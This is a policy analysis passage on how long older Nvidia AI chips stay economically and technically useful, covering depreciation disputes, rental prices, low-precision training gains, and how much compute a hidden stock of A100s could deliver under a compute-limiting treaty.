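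Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* shows that Microsoft's range of two to six years did not change between its 2024 and 2026 financial years. In July 2026, Microsoft announced that it would extend the useful life of its data centre and office buildings from 15 to 25 years, citing its operating history and expected use of them, CFO Dive reports. The change does not apply to the servers inside. It also moves some leases out of capital spending, which lowers Microsoft's reported figure for 2026 from $190 billion to $175 billion without changing what it spends, according to Fortune (2026).

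All of these useful lives cover more than GPUs. "Servers" includes ordinary machines that store files and run websites, and some figures also cover network equipment. Cooper notes that international rules require a company to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately if they have different lives, but American rules do not. A single six-year figure can therefore cover both a GPU and the longer-lasting equipment around it.

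The companies have also had little chance to test these estimates on modern AI chips. Zeoli calculates that if a company's stock of GPUs grows by 50% a year, 61% of them will be two years old or younger. Alphabet spent $80.6 billion on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and charged $13.6 billion in depreciation, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). An H100 that entered service in late 2023 will not reach the end of a six-year accounting life until late 2029.

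### Burry's charge and the replies

In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, attacked these accounting lives as too long, calling the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He thinks the economic life of AI hardware is closer to two or three years, and estimated that the large cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. His fund had recently disclosed options that would gain value if Nvidia's shares fell.

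Burry's claim is about competition from newer chips, not breakage, and about when depreciation is recorded. If the $40,000 H100 has a life of three years instead of six, its owner records an extra $6,667 of depreciation a year for three years, then $6,667 less a year for the next three. A fast-growing company can postpone that reversal because it keeps adding new chips. In Zeoli's model, straight-line depreciation equals 31% of a fleet's cash earnings after running costs if the fleet grows by 50% a year, but 40% if it stops growing.

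Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years based on how long they have seen them last and how heavily they use them, according to National Law Review. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that A100s sold six years earlier were still running at full utilisation, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, so six years was a slight exaggeration at the time. Nvidia has an interest in long estimates, since customers will pay more for a chip they expect to use for longer.

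Mike Intrator, the chief executive of CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's GPUs, said that when a contract for a batch of H100s expired, the company immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original price. This is better evidence than a statement about utilisation, because a customer agreed to pay that price. But CoreWeave chose the example, and its profits and ability to borrow depend on investors believing that old GPUs keep their value.

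The accounting specialists mostly rejected the word "fraud". National Law Review notes that American rules treat a longer life as a revised estimate, not as the correction of an error, provided the company can support it. Cooper adds that a company that assumes an unrealistic life must eventually either record higher expenses or take a loss when it retires the equipment. Amazon's $920 million charge was such a loss, but it does not prove that Amazon's earlier estimate was unreasonable.

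*What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports three reasons that Alpine Macro, an investment research firm, gave for expecting slower depreciation. The firm said that better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, and that companies can answer users' queries with a larger number of old chips. It also expected Chinese buyers to keep buying AI chips on the black market, because China's own chips are behind in quality and quantity. That demand would support the price of old chips.

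Chris Brightman, chief executive of the investment firm Research Affiliates, agrees with Burry on economic life. In Tully's *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (2026), Brightman puts it at about three years and says that an H100 made $36,000 in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. He accepts that the hardware can run much longer. Research Affiliates oversees around $200 billion in investment strategies, so it too has a financial interest in how investors value technology companies.

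Brightman's definition explains part of the result. It counts a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its yearly depreciation and the return that investors want. That test makes sense for someone deciding whether to buy an H100, but an owner cannot recover the purchase price by switching the chip off. The owner will do better to keep it running as long as the rental income exceeds the running costs, unless a newer chip needs the same space or power.

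### The argument over resale

A long accounting life is easier to defend if a company can sell or rent its old GPUs to less demanding customers. Nvidia says that chips used to train the leading models move on to answering users' queries and later to general scientific computing. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, accepts the logic but doubts that the market for older chips is large enough. Unlike most participants in the dispute, he does not work for a company that sells, rents or invests in chips.

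Kshirsagar argues that the number of buyers for used GPUs has not grown nearly as fast as Nvidia's sales. A buyer needs power, cooling, networks and skilled staff, and most organisations that have these are cloud companies with old GPUs of their own to sell. Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every year, before the market has absorbed the previous one, and data centres short of electricity have a further reason to replace old chips early. Kshirsagar compares this with Tesla's price cuts on new cars, after which used Teslas lost 25% to 30% of their value a year.

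Kshirsagar tested the argument against rental prices in December 2025, when an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35. Kshirsagar wrote that these prices had fallen to little more than the cost of running the chips. National Law Review cites similar evidence from resale prices, with some H100 systems selling for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. Rental prices recovered in 2026.

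### Rents from 2023 to late 2026

The table shows what customers paid to rent an H100 for an hour. A spot price is the price of immediate use without a long commitment.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | More than $8 | Market rate |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| December 2025 | $2.10 | Rental index |
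| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Index of actual transactions |

The prices come from different indexes, so small differences between rows mean little. In October 2026, for example, the median advertised rent was $3.53 an hour, while actual transactions were at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The recovery is clear even within a single kind of price, since one-year contract prices rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that H100 rents were still rising in the last week of November.

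The A100 has a longer price history. Amazon's cloud business charged $4.10 an hour for one in 2020, and by September 2026 the market rate was between $1.02 and $1.58, according to Zeoli. The price therefore fell by about 15% to 21% a year. The true fall may be smaller, because the 2020 figure is one large company's list price, and such companies often charge more than smaller competitors.

A100 rents also rose in 2026. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that between March and September, the spot price rose by 20% and the share of available A100s being rented rose from 74% to 90%, even though suppliers offered 13% more of them. Ornn sells data on GPU prices, and these figures cover only the suppliers it tracks.

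In August, CoreWeave disclosed a contract to rent out A100s into 2029, nine years after the model's launch. On Burry's estimate, the chips would have been obsolete for at least six years by then. This is only one contract, so it does not show how many A100s customers will rent in 2029. Intrator also said that prices for older models were at or above where they had been years earlier. That may be true of CoreWeave's own contracts, but it does not fit the market as a whole.

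Ornn's estimates of long-term rents point in the same direction. Ornn puts the hourly price of a five-year A100 contract at 80% of the one-month price, compared with 60% for the H100. Analysts produced these figures, and nobody has to trade at them. A five-year contract signed now would end when the A100 was more than eleven years old, an age no A100 has reached.

The A100 rents for more than its speed would suggest. In September 2026, its rent was 37% to 57% of the H100's, although it has less than a third of the H100's computing power. Much of the demand comes from companies that run finished models, and for that work a chip's memory can matter more than its peak speed. Ornn calculates that an A100 running at full capacity produces a million tokens (pieces of words) from gpt-oss-120b, an open model, for $0.12, compared with $0.27 for an H100. The two measurements used different software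 setups, so the gap may not be exact. Because rent reflects demand for running models as well as training them, a verifier concerned about training can't infer a chip's value for training from its rent.

### When an old chip stops paying

Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to keep running, with about $0.05 going to power and $0.36 to colocation (space and cooling in somebody else's data centre). If the owner pays this all year and rents the chip out 70% of the time, the chip earns between about $2,750 and $6,200 a year after running costs. At a rent of $1.02 an hour, it would cover those costs even if it stood idle 60% of the year.

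Kshirsagar's claim that rents had fallen almost to running costs therefore looks wrong for the A100. Even at the December 2025 rent of $1.35, an A100 earned more than three times Zeoli's estimate of its running costs. That estimate leaves out staff and repairs, and an owner with expensive electricity would pay more, but actual running costs would have to be about three times the estimate for Kshirsagar's claim to hold.

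If A100 rents fell by 18% a year from $1.30, they would reach $0.40 in about six years, when the A100 would be twelve years old. If the chip were idle 30% of the time, its owner would need a rent of about $0.57 to break even, and rents would fall to that level in about four years. Rents rose in 2026, so these dates are not forecasts, but they show that a GPU can still be worth renting out long after a three-year economic life or a six-year accounting life has ended.

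A chip earns most of its money long before that. In Zeoli's example, a $40,000 H100 enters service in the second half of 2023 and earns $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. Zeoli assumes it then earns about $12,000 a year, at a rent of $2.35. The chip pays for itself during its second year, and by the end of that year it has earned about half of its six-year total. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga also find short payback periods at current prices, but they warn that having to reinvest so often could become a risk if demand for AI disappoints.

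Zeoli criticizes the cloud companies for using straight-line depreciation, which ignores this pattern. The alternative is to charge more in the early years. One standard method, sum-of-years-digits, sets each year's charge in proportion to the years of life remaining at the start of that year. For a six-year life, these numbers add up to 21 (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1), so the first year's charge on the H100 is 6/21 of $40,000, or about $11,400, and the last year's is 1/21, or about $1,900. Lenders are already more cautious than the cloud companies are in their accounts. Loans secured on GPUs usually run for three to five years and end before the customer's contract does.

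Zeoli shows a gain of $12,000 in the fourth year, while Brightman shows a loss of $4,400. Brightman subtracts the purchase cost and a return for investors, but this explains only part of the gap, because Zeoli's H100 still makes about $5,300 that year after straight-line depreciation. The rest probably comes from different assumptions about rents and financing. An investor could reasonably use either figure, but the loss doesn't help a verifier, because a chip that loses money under Brightman's definition can still be worth running.

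### What prices can tell a verifier

If a treaty stopped counting chips at the end of their accounting life, their owners would decide when inspectors stop looking. Companies use accounting lives to tell investors how they plan to use their equipment, and can revise them without any change in the chips. Under such a treaty, accounting changes in January 2025 would have removed some of Amazon's equipment from the count a year sooner and kept Meta's in it six months longer. A state could also choose a short life for its own hidden chips.

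A weight based on rent would behave just as oddly. For the H100, it would have fallen by almost 80% between summer 2023 and October 2025, then risen in 2026, even though the chip could do the same number of FLOP per second throughout. An agreement would disturb rents further, because a ban on making new chips would make old ones scarcer and more expensive, while a ban on large training runs would reduce demand for them.

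Rents are better evidence that an old chip is still useful than that it has no use. If customers pay three times the running cost of a six-year-old A100, the model is clearly not useless, and a verifier should doubt claims that it is. A low rent would prove much less, since it could reflect a glut of newer chips.

Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, separates several values that people in the Burry dispute tend to confuse. A chip's exit value is what a buyer would pay for it today, its replacement value is what it would cost to buy the same computing capability now, and its value in use is what it contributes to its owner's work. Exit value and replacement value can both fall sharply when better chips arrive. For a state that can neither sell its hidden chips openly nor buy new ones, only the value in use matters, which depends on how much the state wants the model it is training.

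A state would pay about $350 million a year to run 100,000 A100s at $0.40 an hour each, not counting the cost of hiding them. It would also give up the rent they could earn. On the earlier assumptions, that is $275 million to $620 million a year after running costs, compared with about $1.1 billion for the same number of H100s rented at $2.35 an hour. A state prepared to spend billions on a secret project could afford both the running costs and the lost rent.

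Falling rents therefore make a hidden stock cheaper to keep, because the owner of an aging chip gives up less income by using it secretly. Lower resale prices also mean that a state preparing for an agreement could buy more used chips for the same money, in a market where ownership is already hard to trace. A verifier who discounted chips in line with their price would pay less attention to them just as they became easier to acquire.

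Commercial reasoning would still apply if the state were short of electricity or hidden space. Suppose it could conceal only 10 megawatts and owned 10,000 H100s and 10,000 A100s. The H100s would use most or all of that power and do more computing with it than the A100s could, so the state would run the H100s and leave the A100s switched off, as a cloud company would. The A100s would still be available as a reserve or for a second site, and if the state had no H100s, it would run the A100s instead. A verifier could justify searching for the A100s less urgently only if it had good evidence of how much power the state could hide and how many newer chips the state owned.

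## How far older chips fall behind for training

How much a state loses by training on older chips depends on how quickly each generation can train a model. The table compares one Nvidia data-centre chip from each of five generations. Rubin is the newest generation in volume use. Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that racks of 72 Rubin chips had shipped. The racks brought in $20 billion in their first quarter, about a sixth of the company's revenue (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

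| Chip | Year | 16-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | Fastest format used for training | Speed in that format (teraFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Link speed (GB/s) | Power per chip (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 16-bit | 125 | 16 or 32 | 300 | 0.4 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 16-bit | 312 | 40 or 80 | 600 | 0.8 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 8-bit | 1,979 | 80 | 900 | 1.3 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 4-bit | 9,000 | 192 | 1,800 | 1.8 |
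| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 4-bit | 35,000 | 288 | 3,000 | 2.5 |

A teraFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP per second. Link speed is how fast a chip exchanges data with others in its server or rack. For the first four chips, the power column shows an eighth of an eight-chip server's maximum power, using figures from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Rubin's figure also includes cooling and other equipment, because Nvidia gives only the number of chips that a 100-megawatt site can run.

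A Rubin is 13 times as fast as an A100 if both use 16-bit numbers, but 112 times as fast if each uses its fastest training format. Per kilowatt, the Rubin is only about four times as fast at 16-bit. A state with plenty of A100s but little power would therefore do 16-bit training about a quarter as fast as it would with Rubins, rather than a thirteenth as fast.

Advertised speeds can also mislead because many are "sparse" speeds, which assume that at least two numbers in each group of four are zero. Most training can't use this shortcut, so the table gives dense speeds, which are half as high. For example, IFP lists an eight-chip A100 server at 5 petaFLOP/s (5,000 teraFLOP/s), which matches the sparse speed, while the dense speed is about 2.5 petaFLOP/s.

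### Training with fewer bits

A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible bit patterns, an 8-bit number has 256 and a 4-bit number has 16. Shorter numbers use less memory, take less time to move and need smaller circuits, so designers can fit more circuits on a chip. Halving the bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). On Nvidia's Rubin chip, the 8-bit speed is more than four times the 16-bit speed.

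In Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, a number can only be stored as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor that stretches or shrinks these values to fit the data. If the scale factor is 0.01, the block can contain 0.02 and 0.03 but not 0.025. Always rounding 0.025 up would push the model in one direction, and the error could build up over a long training run. One remedy is to round up or down at random, so the errors roughly cancel out.

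Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, compared several such remedies. They trained models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on up to a trillion tokens of text. When they used 4-bit arithmetic in every layer of the smaller model, training became unstable after 300 billion tokens. Keeping the last 15% of the layers in 16-bit prevented the instability. With their best method, the models' final training error was about 0.8% to 1.2% higher than with 16-bit training. The ranking of the methods kept changing until well after 150 billion tokens, so short tests can make a poor method look good.

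The V100 and A100 have no circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers, and the H100 has none for 4-bit ones. An old chip can still store numbers in these shorter formats and convert them to a longer one before calculating, which saves memory but does not speed up the arithmetic. The A100 can multiply 8-bit integers, however, and Agrusa and colleagues cite methods for training with them, so a state might recover some of the missing speed with enough engineering work.

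### How much of the gain reaches real runs

Nvidia's *Performance* gives the speeds the company measured while training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with software from June 2026. The GB200 and GB300 systems each join 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. The GB300 uses a faster version of the chip, called Blackwell Ultra.

| System | Format | Peak per chip (teraFLOP/s) | Measured per chip (teraFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
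|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8-bit | 1,979 | 822 | 42% |
| GB200 | 8-bit | 5,000 | 2,129 | 43% |
| GB200 | 4-bit | 10,000 | 2,944 | 29% |
| GB300 | 8-bit | 5,000 | 2,646 | 53% |
| GB300 | 4-bit | 15,000 | 3,575 | 24% |

A GB300 chip using 4-bit numbers has 7.6 times the peak speed of an H100 using 8-bit numbers, but it was 4.3 times as fast in the test. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers on the GB200 doubled the peak speed but raised the measured speed by only 38%.

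Much of a training run does not speed up when chips use shorter number formats. Some layers stay in 16-bit, and the chips still spend time exchanging data. Suppose 55% of the time in an 8-bit run goes to arithmetic that is twice as fast in 4-bit. The 4-bit run then takes 45% + 27.5% = 72.5% of the original time, so it is 38% faster. Even if that arithmetic took no time, the run would be only 2.2 times as fast.

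The gain from using 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers can be much smaller. In Nvidia's tests with August 2026 software, it was 2% to 4% on Nemotron 3 Super, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model consists partly of many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

On a B200, 4-bit arithmetic is in theory about four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. *Quartet II* (2026) reports that the whole training process ran 1.48 times as fast for a model with 3.3 billion parameters and 1.68 times as fast for one with 11 billion. Larger models gain more because the arithmetic that 4-bit numbers speed up takes a larger share of their training time.

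In November 2025, Nvidia made the first 4-bit entries in MLPerf, an industry competition for training speed, using 8-bit numbers for the last few steps to improve accuracy. It reported that 2,560 Blackwell chips completed the Llama 405B benchmark three times as fast as the same number of Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) had in an earlier round. This overstates the difference in hardware because part of the gain came from better software. According to Nvidia, new software alone made the GB300 27% faster at training DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, in the three months to June 2026.

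In December 2025, IFP knew of no flagship model trained with 4-bit arithmetic. By June 2026, Nvidia had trained the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra using its 4-bit format, NVFP4, as it reported in *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*. Four-bit training therefore works at a large scale, but one model from Nvidia, which sells the chips, does not show how widely other developers use it.

Claims about Rubin's speed still go beyond what has been measured. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) lists speed gains over the GB300 of 1.6 to 5 times, and the lower figure matches the gain in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia projects that Rubin could train a 10-trillion-parameter model with a quarter as many chips as the GB200, although its peak 4-bit speed is only 3.5 times as high. Better memory and links might make up the difference, but the projection is not a test result. The listed memory speed has also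 fallen, from the 22 terabytes per second that Tom's Hardware reported in January 2026 to the 19.2 that Nvidia lists now.

These Nvidia tests do not include the A100. If an A100 reached 45% of its 16-bit peak, it would run at about 140 teraFLOP/s. That is about a sixth of the H100's 8-bit result and a twenty-fifth of the GB300's 4-bit result.

### The measured pace of improvement

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. For each measure, they fitted a curve of steady exponential growth:

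Y = αe^(βt)

Here t is the year, α sets the starting level and β sets the rate of growth. The doubling time is ln(2)/β.

| Measure | Doubling time, all 102 GPUs | Doubling time, fastest GPU of each year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 1.43 years | 1.32 years |
| Memory size | 3.3 years | 2.7 years |
| Memory speed | 3.4 years | 2.7 years |
| Power | 15 years | 8.5 years |

If chip speed doubles every 1.43 years, a new chip would be 11 times as fast as a five-year-old one but have less than three times as much memory. Training runs that depend heavily on memory would therefore probably speed up by less than 11 times.

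Del Sozzo and colleagues left 8-bit and 4-bit speeds out of their trend, partly because designers can't keep halving the number of bits. They say that "Huang's law", an estimate of GPU progress that mixes number formats, gives a growth rate nearly twice theirs.

This trend may still overstate future progress. It includes the jump in 2016 and 2017, when Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit numbers and then Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Between the V100 in 2017 and Rubin in 2026, 16-bit speed rose 32-fold, doubling every 1.8 years. From the H100 to Rubin, it doubled about every two years. At that pace, a new chip would be less than six times as fast as a five-year-old one in 16-bit arithmetic. Most of the recent increase in advertised speed comes from using numbers with fewer bits.

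### How long old generations trained leading models

Another way to judge old chips is to see when companies stopped using them for their largest models. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. It defined a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The median was 3.9 years (range 2.3 to 4.5) for the five chip designs at least as new as the V100, and 2.6 years for the seven older designs.

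Epoch AI counted a chip design as finished only after seven months without a new frontier model trained on it, since 95% of the gaps between such models on the same chip had been shorter than that. The median excludes designs still in use, so it could change once companies stop using them. Uncertainty about which chips developers used for nine frontier models could also affect the result. Developers often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, which makes the measured lifespans slightly too long.

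IFP used the four-year pattern to predict that Hopper chips would remain useful for frontier training throughout 2026. In December 2025, it found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters mainly used Hopper chips, including the top seven. Most recent frontier models whose hardware was known had also been trained on Hopper chips, and no published model was known to have been trained on Blackwell. IFP warned that future generations might not stay useful for frontier training as long, because Nvidia now releases a new one about every year.

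Whether the pattern held through 2026 is still unclear. The H100 came out in 2022, so it reached the four-year mark this year, but the leading developers have not disclosed enough about their hardware to show whether it trained any of the ten largest models of late 2026. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra needed chips with 4-bit circuits, which Hopper chips like the H100 lack, so at least one large model was not trained on them. Epoch AI's method also has a delay. If the last frontier model trained on H100s appeared this month, the method would not count the H100 as finished until July 2027.

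The 3.9-year figure shows when companies that could buy newer chips stopped using a design for their largest runs, and the size needed to enter the top ten keeps rising. A verifier should therefore not treat it as the age at which a chip can no longer train a large model. On Epoch AI's wider list of notable models, which includes smaller ones, one model came out 6.5 years after the release of the chip design it was trained on.

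### Memory and communication

Training requires holding much more in memory than the finished model. A common method uses about 16 bytes for each parameter: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its latest correction, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for two running averages of past corrections. For 405 billion parameters, that is about 6.5 terabytes, not counting the intermediate results of the calculation. Holding that much would take 23 Rubins, 81 of the larger-memory A100s or 203 of the larger-memory V100s.

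A large cluster has far more memory than this, even if its chips are old. The next table shows how many chips of each kind would match the peak 16-bit speed of 10,000 H100s.

| Chip | Number needed | Total memory (terabytes) | Maximum power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 32 GB | 79,000 | 2,500 | 35 |
| A100, 80 GB | 32,000 | 2,500 | 26 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 800 | 13 |
| Rubin | 2,500 | 700 | 6 |

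The clusters of old chips have about three times as much total memory as the H100 cluster, but it is spread over many more chips. Engineers therefore have to split the model into smaller pieces, and the chips have to exchange more data. In Nvidia's Llama 405B tests, 128 H100s worked together on each piece of text, compared with 32 GB300 chips in the 4-bit test. Nvidia says more memory per chip reduces the time spent waiting for data from other chips.

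The links between chips can matter as much as the chips. Nvidia tested Blackwell Ultra chips in GB300 racks, where fast links join 72 of them, and in ordinary servers, where they join only eight. On DeepSeek-V3, each chip was 79% faster in the large racks than in the servers. On two smaller models that needed only eight chips, the gaps were only 6.5% and 11%, so the links probably account for most of the larger gap. Slow links reduce the speed of mixture-of-experts models most because each token has to be sent to the chips that hold the right experts.

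IFP is more optimistic about older systems. Industry experts told it that most training does not need such large groups of linked chips, and that engineers can design around slow links even in large clusters. IFP also notes that Google joined two eight-chip A100 servers into a group of 16 in 2020. Nvidia's later results suggest that the loss can be substantial for mixture-of-experts models, but a cluster running at half speed can still complete a training run. DeepSeek trained the original V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China.

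### More chips, and chips of different ages

Using more chips also makes interruptions more frequent. Meta's run on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly about every three hours. Matching that run's peak 16-bit speed would take about 52,000 A100s, and if each A100 failed as often as each H100 did, the run would stop about once an hour. Engineers would have to save copies of the model more often and restart faster to avoid losing much of their work.

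The number of chips that can usefully share a training run is also limited. Engineers usually give each group of chips its own copy of the model and different text to learn from, then average the groups' corrections to the model. Adding groups means more text in each step, but beyond a certain point the extra text barely improves the correction, so the extra chips save little time. Old chips reach this limit sooner because it takes more of them to reach a given speed.

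A state with a mixed stock has to divide the work carefully. Suppose it combines 1,000 H100s with 1,000 A100s and gives every chip the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic. The H100s will spend most of each step waiting for the A100s, and the whole cluster will be about as fast as 630 H100s, so the state would do better to leave the A100s switched off. If it could divide the work exactly in proportion to each chip's speed, the cluster would be as fast as about 1,315 H100s.

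Dividing a training run between older and newer chips is difficult because they also differ in memory and link speed, but developers have some experience using several kinds. Epoch AI found four frontier models whose developers had used more than one chip design, though possibly at different stages. In its work on the longest useful training runs, Epoch AI also concluded that engineers could add newly bought chips mid-run. A state could avoid most of the difficulty by giving its older chips a separate task, such as generating practice problems and answers for the main model to learn from.

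### Slower chips and impossible runs

A100s and V100s can still train large models despite these limits. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on V100s in 2020. The lack of 4-bit circuits does not make the trained model worse, because both chips can train in 16-bit precision, the standard against which Agrusa and colleagues judge 4-bit training.

A training run becomes impossible if the chips together cannot hold the model in memory, or if the state cannot connect enough of them. It becomes impractical if better methods would overtake it before it finished. These limits depend on the size of the stock and the model, so a verifier cannot judge them from a chip's age. For example, training a 405-billion-parameter model by the method above would take more memory than 100 V100s have, but 10,000 would have enough.

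A verifier still needs to weight each chip by its speed. An A100 usually counts as about a third of an H100, but this falls to about a sixth if the H100 gets the full benefit of 8-bit numbers and the A100 uses 16-bit ones. A third is the safer weight because a state might learn to train with the A100's 8-bit integer circuits. A V100 counts as about an eighth of an H100 if both use 16-bit numbers, and about a sixteenth if the H100 uses 8-bit ones.

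## How much an ageing stock can still train

Suppose a state hid 100,000 A100s before an agreement began and can't replace any that break. Each peaks at 312 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so together they are about as fast as 31,500 H100s. A utilisation of 35% is slightly below the 40% assumed earlier for H100s, which leaves room for older links and awkward repairs. At that rate the stock performs:

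100,000 chips × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.35 ≈ 1.09 × 10^19 FLOP per second

That comes to about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP a year. If no chips fail, the stock reaches 10^24 FLOP, the lowest proposed threshold for a ban, in just over a day. It takes about 11 days to reach 10^25, 106 days to reach 10^26 and 2.9 years to reach 10^27.

### Failures during a run

A chip that dies early in a run does no work for the rest of it. If chips fail at a constant rate λ, the compute that the stock has performed after t years is:

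C(t) = R × (1 − e^(−λt)) ÷ λ

Here R is the compute the stock would perform in a year if all its chips kept working. Solving for t gives the time the stock needs to reach a total of C:

t = −ln(1 − λC/R) ÷ λ

A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 2.9 years (C/R) if no chips failed. At a failure rate of 9% a year, it would take 3.4 years (λC/R = 0.26). The table gives results for other failure rates and utilisations. Its columns for 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP leave failures out.

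| Utilisation | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP, 0.4% fail a year | 10^27 FLOP, 9% fail | 10^27 FLOP, 30% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15 days | 148 days | 4.1 years | 5.1 years | Never |
| 35% | 11 days | 106 days | 2.9 years | 3.4 years | 6.8 years |
| 45% | 8 days | 82 days | 2.3 years | 2.5 years | 3.8 years |

The failure records support failure rates up to about 9%. The 30% column is an extreme case, using the rate in *GATE*, which those records contradict. At that rate the stock could perform at most R ÷ λ, or about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, however long it ran. It would only just finish the run at 35% utilisation, and at 25% the last chips would fail before the run was finished.

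Failures hardly affect the shorter runs. Even at a failure rate of 30% a year, the 106-day run would take only five days longer. Within the range the records support, utilisation matters more than failures. Lowering utilisation from 45% to 25% adds almost two years to the longest run, while raising the annual failure rate from 0.4% to 9% adds about six months at 35% utilisation. A verifier estimating what the stock could do would therefore learn more from assessing the skill of the state's engineers than from a better estimate of the failure rate.

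### The same stock after five years

How much value the stock has lost after five years depends on whether a verifier compares it with a fixed compute threshold, the world's total compute, or the compute needed to train a model of a fixed level of ability. The table shows the stock's value after five years, relative to its starting value, at each of the three failure rates.

| Yardstick | 0.4% fail a year | 9% fail | 30% fail |
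|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | 98% | 64% | 22% |
| Share of the world's compute, if the total grows 3.3-fold a year | 0.25% | 0.16% | 0.06% |
| Fixed level of ability, if methods improve sixfold a year | 7,600 times | 5,000 times | 1,700 times |

The lowest and highest failure rates differ by a factor of about four after five years, while the world-compute and ability yardsticks differ by a factor of three million. Better failure data therefore can't resolve disagreements between people who use different yardsticks.

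Measured against a fixed threshold, the stock's capacity falls only as chips fail. After five years of use, the stock would need 130 days to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP if 4% of its chips failed each year, and 170 days if 9% did. Even at 30%, it would finish in about 20 months.

### Growth in the world's compute

The growth figure of 3.3-fold a year comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* and describes the total capacity of AI chips from all the major designers since 2022. At that rate, the world's compute would grow about 390-fold in five years. The 31,500 H100-equivalents in the example are now about one part in 1,400 of the world total, and would fall to about one part in 550,000 even if none of the chips failed.

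Growth slowed in the latest year to the 2.6-fold that Li found. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If sales kept growing at that pace, the total's growth would approach the same rate, which would multiply the total by about 100 in five years.

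A 390-fold rise would also run into limits on electricity. It would mean going from roughly 44 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 to about 17 billion. At the efficiency of Nvidia's Rubin chips, those would draw nearly 5 terawatts, more than all the world's power stations now produce on average. More efficient chips could ease the problem, but a 400-fold rise looks like the high end of what could happen by 2031, even without an agreement.

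The difference between 100-fold and 400-fold matters little. Either would make the stock a negligible share of the total, which is enough for someone who accepts this yardstick, and someone who rejects it would still object that the hidden chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in a few months.

### How fast training methods improve

Measured against a fixed level of ability, the stock can gain value as training methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the speed of this progress. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of ability. They then assumed that ability depends on training compute as follows:

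C = k × ln(F) + b

C is now a model's ability and F is the compute used to train it. The constant k gives the gain in ability from more compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but not in method. They had enough data for three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

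e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate is very uncertain, mainly because k is uncertain. The three families give factors of about 5, 4 and 20, and the full range is from no improvement to 50-fold a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to drop it. When they followed the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

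The next table shows how long the 100,000 A100s would need to train a model that takes 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. It assumes that 4% of the chips fail each year, including the years before the run starts.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Run starts now | Run starts in 2 years | Run starts in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
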